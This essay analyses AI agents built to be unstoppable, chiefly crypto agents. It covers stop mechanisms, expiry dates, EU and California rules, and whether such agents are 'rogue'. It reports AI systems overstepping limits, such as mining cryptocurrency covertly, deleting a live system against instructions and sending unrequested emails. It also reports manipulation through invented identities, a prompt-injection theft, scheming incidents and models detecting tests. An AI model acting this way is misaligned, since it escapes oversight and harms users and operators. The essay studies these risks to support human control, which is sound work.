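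## Reasons to build unstoppable agents, and rules that require a stop mechanism

An agent that nobody can stop may be useful to the people who deal with it, because they don't have to trust its operator not to interfere. Some developers are building such agents for this reason, while lawmakers in Europe and California have tried to make sure that people can stop certain automated systems.

### What the builders want

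For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) held interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 13 people experienced in deploying agents on blockchains and in trusted execution environments (TEEs). The interviewees included five developers, three founders and two researchers. The study also draws on recordings of ten talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference. Hu and colleagues recruited interviewees through emails and personal contacts, so the small sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. It can't show what ordinary users or victims think.

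The main motive was trust. One developer said that people trust an agent with a token because the agent holds the keys, so no human can suddenly sell everything. Another said that nobody should deposit money with an agent without proof that it has no back door, which a TEE can help provide. The creator of a social app liked that an agent keeps carrying out a group's policy after the people who wrote it have left, and that everyone can check its payments on the blockchain. A fourth interviewee thought that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". This is the weakest reason, because agents in a British government test invented human identities to manipulate people.

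The best version of the argument for unstoppable agents is that an operator can use one to make a promise he can't break. Suppose someone offers $10,000 to the first person who solves a problem. If he can empty the prize fund, anyone who works on the problem has to trust him or be able to sue him. If only an agent can release the money, and nobody can alter the agent, people need only check its program and its balance. This is most useful to strangers in different countries who are dealing in sums too small to justify a lawsuit. It also protects the operator, because nobody gains by threatening a person who has no control over the money.

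The argument deals with dishonest operators, but users still have to trust the AI model. Hu and colleagues call this a dilemma because the measures that keep out a dishonest operator also prevent an honest one from correcting the agent's mistakes.

The interviewees also had worries. One compared the risk to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". The creator of the social app said that agents had posted material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. A developer at a decentralized cloud company pointed out that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good. Builders had not foreseen many of these problems before they launched their agents.

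They also doubted that today's agents are as independent as people claim. A manager at a finance company noted that the models and the logic connecting them do not run on a blockchain. A game developer said that most agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data or access to other services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that owning a wallet does not free an agent from human control. So most builders are describing a goal that their agents have not reached.

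Another motive may be avoiding blame. One developer believed his team was legally responsible for an agent because they controlled whether it kept running, even though someone else had launched its token. If liability follows control, operators have a reason to give up control, unless the law also holds them responsible for launching an agent they can't stop.

### Whether a power to stop would ruin the promise

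Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of such an agent because it returns central control to a human. But someone who can stop an agent can't necessarily change what it does. The makers of tee_hee_he, for example, could have cut the agent's power even while they were locked out of its X account.

However, an operator who can stop an agent can use that power to break a promise to its customers. Suppose an agent insures crops and holds $100,000, and its operator keeps whatever is left at the end of the season. After a drought, it owes farmers $80,000. If the operator can stop the agent before it pays and keep the whole fund, he gains $80,000. The solution is to limit what happens to the money after a stop. The smart contract that holds it could pay all the claims first and return the rest to customers, so the operator would gain nothing by stopping the agent early.

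A delay also helps, because seven days' notice would give customers time to find other insurance before the agent stopped. But a fraudulent agent could keep cheating people during those seven days, so it would be better to block new customers at once and delay only the closure of existing accounts.

The power to stop an agent can also be shared, so that no one can use it alone. Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, considered a version of this in which a charitable trust would hold the AI's assets and a board of trustees would guide it. For a simpler arrangement, suppose five people hold stop keys, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to stop the agent for a bribe and a 20% chance of being out of reach in an emergency.

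| Keys needed to stop the agent | Chance that enough holders would take a bribe | Chance that too few can be reached in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

With these invented figures, requiring two or three keys protects users from most bribery and leaves a good chance of stopping the agent when necessary. The calculation assumes that the key holders act independently, but friends or colleagues might not. Forkast reports the same objection to a proposal for reversible Ethereum payments, since members of the panel that would decide disputes might collude.

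Limits like these don't protect an agent from a government that can arrest the key holders. A service that publishes leaked documents might spread its keys over several countries, but a state, or several states working together, could still coerce enough people. Any power to stop such a service takes away part of what its users want. But the interviewees mostly talked about managing funds, awarding grants, running votes and playing characters in games. In those uses, people mainly need protection from a dishonest insider, and a narrow, shared power to stop the agent would preserve most of that protection.

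### What can go wrong when an agent has its own money

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that the features builders value also create new kinds of harm. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme.

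They identify three dangers. The first, which they call autonomy, is that nobody may be able to remove the contract, so it could keep attracting victims even after the agent has stopped. The second, anonymity, is that investigators may be unable to find out which agent wrote the contract, or whether an agent wrote it at all. The third, automaticity, is that a contract can pay people without them having to trust whoever is behind it. The agent could use its profits to offer a reward for a crime, and the contract might pay out long after somebody had shut the agent down.

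Builders argue that automatic execution makes a promise reliable because nobody can break it. That reassures a farmer who buys insurance, but it also reassures a hired criminal, who has even less chance of enforcing an agreement in court.

The incidents that Marino and Juels cite are milder. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. An attacker fed commands to another agent, AIxbt, and got it to transfer $100,000 in ether. Alibaba researchers discovered that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. These cases show that agents make expensive mistakes and sometimes acquire resources without permission, but none of them shows an agent that its operator was unable to stop.

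Marino and Juels concede that exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds and Ethereum has reversed a theft, which would make the harms milder. Critics might also object that human fraudsters already run pyramid schemes that nobody can remove. Marino and Juels answer that agents can work at a much larger scale, make errors of their own and adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. Scale is probably the most important difference, because investigators who can handle ten fraudulent contracts a week may not be able to handle ten thousand.

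They propose testing, before launch, whether a model tends to write fraudulent contracts or can learn to use cryptocurrency by itself. Once an agent has money, they suggest spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, and kill switches in the contracts it writes. They don't want these controls to apply to other blockchain users, partly because those users would resist them. Someone would then have to work out which accounts belong to agents, and anonymity makes this difficult.

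### Expiry dates and renewals

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, is also concerned about agents that nobody intended to be harmful. In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 essay for The Atlantic, he warned that people might set agents going and forget about them, and that the agents would keep running as circumstances changed. He discussed the essay in October 2024 on a Lawfare podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*.

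Zittrain based his remedy on the internet, where every packet of data carries a number called its "time to live". Each router that forwards the packet subtracts one from this number and discards the packet at zero, so a misdirected packet can't circulate forever. He suggested a similar standard for agents, which would wind down after a set number of actions, length of time or amount of impact. Agents meant to last longer could get closer scrutiny.

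The limit on packets works because independent routers enforce it, whatever the sender wants. An agent's expiry date is usually a line in its own program, which can be deleted by the operator or by an agent that can rewrite itself. To enforce the date as routers enforce the packet limit, hosts and model providers would have to check it and refuse expired agents, and a single host that didn't check could keep an agent running. Hu and colleagues describe a proposal called Know Your Agent that could help. Agents would register an identity and build a reputation, and a network of hosts could restrict or revoke those that misbehaved. An agent with a bad record might register again under another name, unless new agents started with few privileges.

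A smart contract that holds an agent's money can enforce an expiry date by rejecting the agent's transactions after that date. The agent could withdraw everything beforehand, so the contract also needs a daily withdrawal limit. Suppose it releases at most $50 a day for 30 days, and the agent costs $20 a day to run. The agent could save $900 by the expiry date, enough to run for another 45 days. A limit of $25 a day would let it save only $150, enough for about a week, but would leave it little to spend on its work.

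An expiry date is also a guess about how long an agent will be useful. The alternative is to require a person to renew the agent regularly, for example once a month, and have it stop if nobody does. This deals better with lost keys than a stop mechanism that requires them. If stopping an agent takes three of five keys, and each holder has a 10% chance of losing their key each year, there is a 77% chance that after ten years too few keys will remain to stop it that way. If renewing the agent took three keys instead, the same losses would stop it.

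But people forget things, and an agent whose operator misses one monthly renewal in twenty has only a 54% chance of running for a full year. If it stopped only after two missed months in a row, the chance would rise to 97%, but a forgotten agent would run for an extra month. An operator tired of reminders could also write a script that renews the agent automatically. The agent would then keep running after he had forgotten about it, which is what Zittrain wanted to prevent. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent might deceive people into approving its requests without thinking.

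An agent could instead expire when it performs badly, as Spore.fun's agents were supposed to. This would remove agents that fail financially, but not those that make plenty of money from fraud.

### Smart contracts with an escape hatch

The smart contracts an agent has made may keep running after the agent stops. Under ordinary contract law, a contract may let one party terminate it, both parties can agree to cancel or change it, and a court can set it aside. Marino and Juels (2016), in *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, point out that these tools often fail on smart contracts, and develop standards for versions that would work.

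The code has to provide for each tool in advance. If it has no instruction for cancelling, the contract will keep running even if the parties agree to cancel it. A judge can order a person to return money, but a court order has no effect on the contract itself unless its author gave a key to a court or to someone who obeys one.

Marino made a similar case to programmers after somebody drained The DAO in June 2016. Hacking Distributed's *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (2016) argues that contracts will always contain mistakes and should therefore include clean ways to modify or undo them, which The DAO lacked. He had been recommending this since a conference the previous October.

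Each kind of escape hatch has its own weakness:

- If either party can cancel alone, the contract no longer guarantees anything, because the loser of a bet can cancel before paying.
- If both have to agree, the one who is cheating can refuse.
- If an outside judge decides, the parties have to trust the judge, and a thief who steals the judge's key can interfere with every contract that relies on it.

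Cancelling also doesn't recover money that a contract has already paid out. The contract could hold each payment for a few days first, but honest sellers would then have to wait for their money.

These tools also belong to the parties to the agreement, who may not include the agent's victims. Scott Shambaugh, for example, had no contract with MJ Rathbun to cancel. Protecting outsiders would mean giving one of the keys to someone who represents them, such as a regulator or an independent trustee.

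An agent that intends to defraud people has no reason to include an escape hatch. Developers could build one into the software that agents use to create contracts, but Marino and Juels note in their later paper that agents may learn to make their own tools. So escape hatches are most useful against honest mistakes, which are probably common.

### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Governments can require some of these mechanisms by law, but a legal duty needs a person or company to carry it out. Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is the closest rule to a general requirement for a stop mechanism in smart contracts, though it covers only contracts that carry out agreements to share data. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that the duty falls on companies that sell applications using such contracts, and on anyone whose work involves deploying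 them for others. They must provide a safe way to terminate or interrupt the contract, control access to it, and keep records of its transactions and code.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It argued that terms such as "robustness" lacked clear definitions, and that a stop mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can alter. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) supported the deletion, arguing that the rule was unworkable.

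The complaint about vague terms is reasonable, but the technical objection is weaker. Although the record is permanent, an author can include a stop function before deploying a contract, and many contracts on Ethereum have admins. The rule is incompatible only with contracts that their authors want to be unstoppable.

The European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) recommended keeping Article 36, because deleting it would remove minimum safeguards for keeping smart contracts secure and controllable. That committee only advises the two committees in charge. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, kept the deletion. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October. On November 19, the French human rights group LDH and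 its allies were still urging lawmakers to change the package, in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Article 36 therefore remains in force for now.

Even if it survives, it will hardly affect unrecallable agents, because a contract that holds an agent's money is not a data-sharing agreement. Even if an agent did deploy a data-sharing contract, without a company behind it there would be nobody to carry out the duty.

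### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Among other things, those people must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, must build in this ability. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

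Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category includes AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps run critical infrastructure. An agent that trades cryptocurrency, writes software or argues with people online would usually fall outside it, however hard it was to stop.

A provider that launched a high-risk agent without a stop mechanism would break the Act, and the authorities could fine the provider if they could identify it. But a fine wouldn't halt the agent, and if the agent had no operator, there would be no organisation to assign someone to stop it.

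The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed, as part of a separate omnibus on AI, postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers adopted the omnibus on July 8, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

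### California's "full shutdown" clause

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million and use more than 10^26 calculations, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

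The shutdown would have covered the training of a model and any copies or modified versions under the developer's control. This limit made compliance possible, since a company can't switch off weights that strangers have downloaded, but it also excluded agents running on those weights. The clause would have covered an agent that used a model on the developer's own servers, even if the agent had no operator, though developers can already stop such agents.

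Another part of the bill applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to be able to shut off everything that customer was using to train or run models. This duty fell on the host, which even an agent without an operator has. But the threshold was set for companies training the world's largest models, and an agent renting one graphics processor for $20 a day would have been far below it.

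## Whether an agent that nobody can stop is thereby rogue

Many people would call an AI agent rogue if nobody could stop it. By that definition, a developer who launches such an agent has created a rogue one, however well it behaves. If the definition is wrong, an agent that nobody can stop is not necessarily rogue, and perhaps some rogue agents can be stopped.

### The argument and its premises

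One way to reconstruct the reasoning is as follows:

1. An agent is rogue when human control over it has ended.
2. Human control over an agent requires the power to stop it.
3. Nobody can stop this agent.
4. Therefore, this agent is rogue.

Published definitions support parts of this argument, though they mostly refer to loss of control rather than rogue agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is concerned with AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. In its glossary, control "includes adjusting or halting" a system's behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* uses the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, whether somebody deployed them to last or they escaped.

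If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Whether anybody can stop a particular agent is a question of fact, and the answer depends on how much time and money people have. The other two premises are conceptual and ambiguous. "Human control" could mean the operator's control or anybody's. The power to stop an agent could be just one part of full control, or it could be necessary for any control at all, and the argument works only if it is necessary.

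### How two definitions treat the power to regain control

The 2026 Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that its operator has forgotten but could shut down with one command meets at most the first of these conditions.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required instead that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the glossary of the 2026 edition still has that wording. The two wordings can give different answers. If people could stop an AI only by cutting off a continent's electricity, the path would be clear but extremely costly. Conversely, nobody at first saw a way to stop the WannaCry worm, but stopping it turned out to cost no more than a domain name.

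Neither wording mentions harm. But the 2026 report also lists three requirements for such a scenario: an AI able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. An agent that its author made unstoppable but that behaves well could fit the definition without having the harmful propensity. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition because he takes it to cover only catastrophic risks, but its wording doesn't limit it to those. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stated that an irreversible loss of control of some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic".

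Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, assesses loss of control mainly by the harm it causes. Its *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviews 130 works and identifies 40 scenarios of losing control, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. It rates scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm includes both stopping the AI from doing further damage and stopping whatever it has already set in motion, such as an epidemic that would continue after the AI that released the virus was switched off.

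They then distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. An example is a coding AI that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

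Eight of the 12 detailed scenarios are bounded and four are strict. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They separate the two at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.

The power to regain control therefore matters less in Apollo's taxonomy than in the Safety Report. In a bounded scenario, people eventually regain control, but the damage done before then makes the scenario serious. The taxonomy also covers only bad outcomes. It defines persistence as the difficulty of interrupting harm, so an agent that does no harm has no persistence, however long it runs.

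Apollo's chart is no help with such an agent either. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. They considered this good enough for their 12 scenarios, but it leaves no place on the chart for a harmless program that nobody can stop, or for a disaster that somebody stops within an hour. Those cases test whether "unstoppable" and "rogue" mean the same thing.

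### Unstoppable programs that seem harmless

Three hypothetical examples challenge the argument. The first is a program that writes and publishes a poem every day, earns enough to pay for its own hosting, and has no owner or host who can stop it. The argument implies that this program is rogue.

A defender could accept this and say that "rogue" is only a description. But then calling an agent rogue would no longer be a reason to worry about it. It would be more sensible to apply the criterion only to agents that could do serious harm, which makes the program's capabilities important. If it can produce nothing but poems, it is practically harmless. If it is a general-purpose agent with a wallet and an internet connection that happens to have written only poems, its record is weak evidence of what it will do next, because a stranger might persuade it to do something else.

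The second example is a smart contract that holds $12,000 and pays a retired employee $100 a month for ten years. It has no admin key, so its author can't stop the payments even if he finds out that the employee stole from him. Yet he seems to have a good deal of control over what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. The author set a goal, and the contract achieves it more reliably because he can't interfere. But he has lost the ability to change his mind, which Chin and colleagues also consider necessary for staying in control.

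This contract is only a limited counterexample, because it makes no choices. Anyone who can read its code knows what it will do for the next ten years, which partly makes up for being unable to stop it. Nobody can predict an agent that runs on a language model that well.

In the third example, an agent obeys every instruction from the person who launched it, except an instruction to stop. This is hard to imagine consistently, because the launcher could tell the agent to do nothing for a hundred years, or to give away its money so that its hosts cut it off. If the agent obeys, the launcher has in effect stopped it, and if it refuses all such orders, it is much less obedient than the example assumed.

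In a more coherent version, the agent must always be doing something, but its launcher can choose what. The launcher could keep it busy with harmless arithmetic indefinitely, and so would have substantial control over it without being able to stop it. The premise that control requires the ability to stop an agent is therefore too strong.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models does not settle whether humans have lost control of an agent that its launcher can still direct but nobody can shut down. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code as referring to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Such wording usually means losing all the listed abilities, and on that reading the launcher has not lost control, because he can still direct the agent. But Stix and colleagues think that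 failing to direct a system reliably could satisfy the wording by itself, and if so, failing to shut it down could too.

People may not need the power to stop an agent in order to control it, but a weaker premise still holds, that they probably need this power to keep control if the agent malfunctions. The launcher's control depends entirely on the agent continuing to obey, whereas cutting off its electricity works whether it obeys or not. If the agent had a 1% chance each year of ceasing to obey, the launcher would have a nearly 10% chance of losing his only means of control within ten years.

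Chin and colleagues argue that people mainly need control over the things they care about, such as food and friendships, and may be able to keep it without directly controlling AI. Most email users can't stop anyone from sending spam, for example, but a good filter leaves them in control of their inboxes. They would lose that control if an agent learned to get past every filter. People can therefore live safely alongside some unstoppable agents, depending on what the agents do and how well people can protect themselves.

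### Agents that seem rogue but that somebody could stop

Researchers often call an agent rogue even when somebody can still stop it. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a deployment is rogue if the agents run without human knowledge or permission. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents may do, defines *rogue actions* as inappropriate uses of tools that diverge from the user's intent. An attacker may cause them by hiding instructions in an email, or they may arise without any attacker. In one case, a browsing agent failed to find what it was looking for, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent emails that nobody had asked for.

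*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, describes another case. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it. The service was down for 13 hours.

The criteria sort four cases differently:

| Case | Can somebody stop it? | Did somebody permit it to run? | Is it doing what its user intended? |
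|---|---|---|---|
| A poetry program that nobody can end | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that has escaped from its developer to a stranger's server | Yes, the server's owner | No | No |
| A fraud agent that its operator chooses to leave running | Yes, the operator | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's coding agent | Yes, the company | Yes | No |

If "rogue" means that nobody can stop the agent, only the poetry program is rogue, and it is the least worrying of the four. METR's criterion applies to the escaped agent. The criterion in *Sapien* applies to both the escaped agent and the Amazon agent's actions.

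A defender of the argument could reply that a server's owner has no real power over an agent he doesn't know about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports this to some extent. According to the paper, people's capacity to intervene depends on whether they can observe what an AI is doing, trace it to its source, act with authority, and interrupt it while essential services continue. Sekoia had the means to remove PlugX but lacked the authority to do so in most countries. The paper concludes that control can become difficult long before an AI is impossible to shut down.

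But one phone call could alert the server's owner, so control would be too easy to regain for the agent to meet the Safety Report's definition. A defender who still counts this agent as rogue is using a criterion other than whether someone can stop it.

The fraud agent is not rogue under any of the three criteria, and this seems right. A criminal is using it as a tool, and its victims should blame him. Bollinger and colleagues exclude malicious use from their study for the same reason. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer is a less clear case, because the operator may not have directed it. If the agent acted on its own, the post was a rogue action as *Sapien* uses the term, even though the operator could have stopped the agent at any time.

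Bollinger and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of chatbot conversations. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. People share more transcripts of strange behaviour than of dull conversations, so the figures don't show how common scheming is overall. But a person can normally stop a chatbot by closing the chat window, so if these incidents count as rogue behaviour, an agent can be rogue even when someone can stop it.

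Lawmakers have also considered a criterion based on behaviour. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which defines loss of control partly as acting contrary to instructions or beyond the scope operators intended. The definition doesn't require that control be hard to regain, and it would cover the Amazon incident and probably thousands of trivial ones.

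### When the surroundings change and the agent does not

A critic could also object that the criterion makes an agent's status depend on facts about other people. Suppose an unrecallable agent keeps all its money in a token that nobody can freeze. The issuer then changes the token's contract and gains the power to freeze the agent's money, which would leave it unable to pay its hosts. By the criterion, the agent is no longer rogue, although its program, memory and behaviour have not changed. Likewise, if a blockchain's token holders voted to let themselves delete programs, every rogue program on it could stop being rogue.

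Both this objection and the reply to it are constructed, but some published work supports the reply. Control is a relation between two parties, so a change in either can end or restore it. A forest fire, for example, comes under control when enough firefighters arrive, even if it is burning as fiercely as before. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines one system's control over another as the ability to influence it so as to bring about the states that the first system wants. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Bollinger and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree and as a property of the whole system in which a model operates.

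The reply works well for "out of control" but is less convincing for "rogue", which people also use as a criticism. A rogue trader makes trades that his bank has not authorised. He is rogue even though the bank can dismiss him as soon as it finds out, and changing its rules on dismissal would not make him honest.

If control is a relation, we also have to specify whose control has ended. If halting an agent would cost $2 million, the agent is outside the control of a city police force with $100,000 to spend but within the control of a national government. The Safety Report's definition requires that the AI be outside anyone's control. The Institute for Security and Technology, which Bollinger and colleagues quote, instead bases its definition on whether the operator can still prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to a safe state. If an agent starts to misbehave after its operator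 has lost the only key, but a hosting company can still easily unplug the machine, the operator has lost control by the institute's definition, but nobody has by the Safety Report's.

### Losing the power to stop by accident or on purpose

An operator can lose the power to stop an agent by accident, such as by mislaying a key, or give it up on purpose. The agent can also take that power away, such as by changing a password. Several works on loss of control include both accidents and deliberate choices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios that range from accidental to intentional, and warns that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. It gives the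 example of ChaosGPT, an agent that was instructed to cause harm but achieved nothing.

The 2026 Safety Report suggests that people might direct an AI to undermine human control because they are malicious, because they think people should have less control over AI, or because they have become attached to an AI and want to free it from restrictions for ethical reasons. Chin and colleagues cite Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good, but that control over others can amount to slavery and some kinds of control over AI might be wrong too. Anyone who agrees will not regard the end of human control as bad in itself.

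Deliberately giving up control of an agent is arguably less blameworthy than losing it by accident. Someone who plans to give up control can test the agent first, limit its funds, set an expiry date and warn the people who will deal with it. When control is lost by accident, these precautions may not be in place. If the agent itself removed the control, that is also evidence of how it is likely to behave. The makers of tee_hee_he told it to change its passwords, so the change was no cause for alarm. An office assistant that changed the password to its employer's account without permission would be alarming, even if the employer could recover the account in five minutes.

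However, operators can accept a risk only for themselves. The people whom the agent later harms did not agree to the risk, and they are no better off because somebody planned the release. Deliberate release also only partly fits the category of malicious use, in which a human directs an AI to cause harm, because a human directs the agent only at the start.

Permission can also go out of date. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes a hypothetical agent that keeps acting for its owner after the owner's death. Nobody can override it, because its protection comes from the infrastructure "rather than from any custodian's forbearance". The owner authorised the agent but can't revise its instructions when the law changes or the family needs the money. Hu and Fangting call agents that outlive their owners "feralized", which may be a better word than "rogue"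 because an agent can lose its owner without having disobeyed anyone.

Hu and Fangting also write that responsibility for sovereign agents spreads across model providers, chip makers, compute networks and token holders. But the person who launched the agent is still responsible for launching it. Whether somebody gave up control on purpose affects whom to blame and what to expect from the agent, but not whether anyone can stop it now.

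### A narrower criterion, or an aggravating factor

A defender of the argument could answer most of these objections by narrowing the criterion. An agent would then be rogue if it chooses its own actions, could seriously harm people who have not accepted the risk, and nobody can halt, retrieve or reliably redirect it within the time and cost that the possible harm would justify. This would exclude the payment contract, because it chooses nothing, and a program that can only write poems, because it can't seriously harm anyone. It would also exclude the agent that won't stop, as long as its launcher can reliably redirect it. But a general-purpose agent that nobody can halt or redirect would count as rogue even if it has behaved perfectly so far.

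The reason for counting an agent that nobody can stop as rogue before it misbehaves is that waiting may be disastrous. People can trust an ordinary agent provisionally because they can stop it later, but with an unrecallable agent the first sign of trouble comes too late. A good record is also weak evidence, because models now regularly recognise when somebody is testing them, according to the 2026 Safety Report. Checking who holds an agent's keys and who could shut down its hosts is often easier than finding out what it will do in a year.

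The rival view is that being unrecallable makes misbehaviour worse but is not itself misbehaviour. Suppose the expected harm from an agent is the chance that it misbehaves, multiplied by the harm it would then do each day and the number of days until somebody stops it. The figures here are invented:

| Agent | Chance of misbehaving | Harm per day | Days until somebody stops it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
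| Poetry program that nobody can end | 2% | $0 | 3,650 | $0 |
| Fraud agent that somebody can stop | 100% | $1,000 | 6 | $6,000 |
| Trading agent that somebody can stop | 2% | $1,000 | 6 | $120 |
| The same trading agent, if nobody can stop it for ten years | 2% | $1,000 | 3,650 | $73,000 |

The unstoppable trading agent will probably never do anything wrong, but its expected harm is about twelve times that of an agent already committing fraud. This supports the defender's case, because it shows that the ability to stop an agent can matter a great deal before anything has gone wrong. But being unstoppable only multiplies the harm an agent would otherwise be expected to do, so the poetry program's expected harm stays at zero however long it runs. Apollo's taxonomy needs severity as well as persistence for the same reason.

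Even if the multiplier can be so large, one reason not to count such an agent as rogue is that the word would then be useless as an alarm. People could apply it only to agents they could no longer stop at an acceptable cost. They couldn't apply it to an agent that had just escaped to a server whose owner could still unplug it, which is when an alarm would do the most good.

Calling every such agent rogue would also draw attention away from the person who launched it. An unstoppable agent that does exactly what its designer intended has not disobeyed anyone. If it is dangerous, the designer is at fault, just as someone who sends a lorry without brakes down a hill is reckless whether or not it hits anyone.
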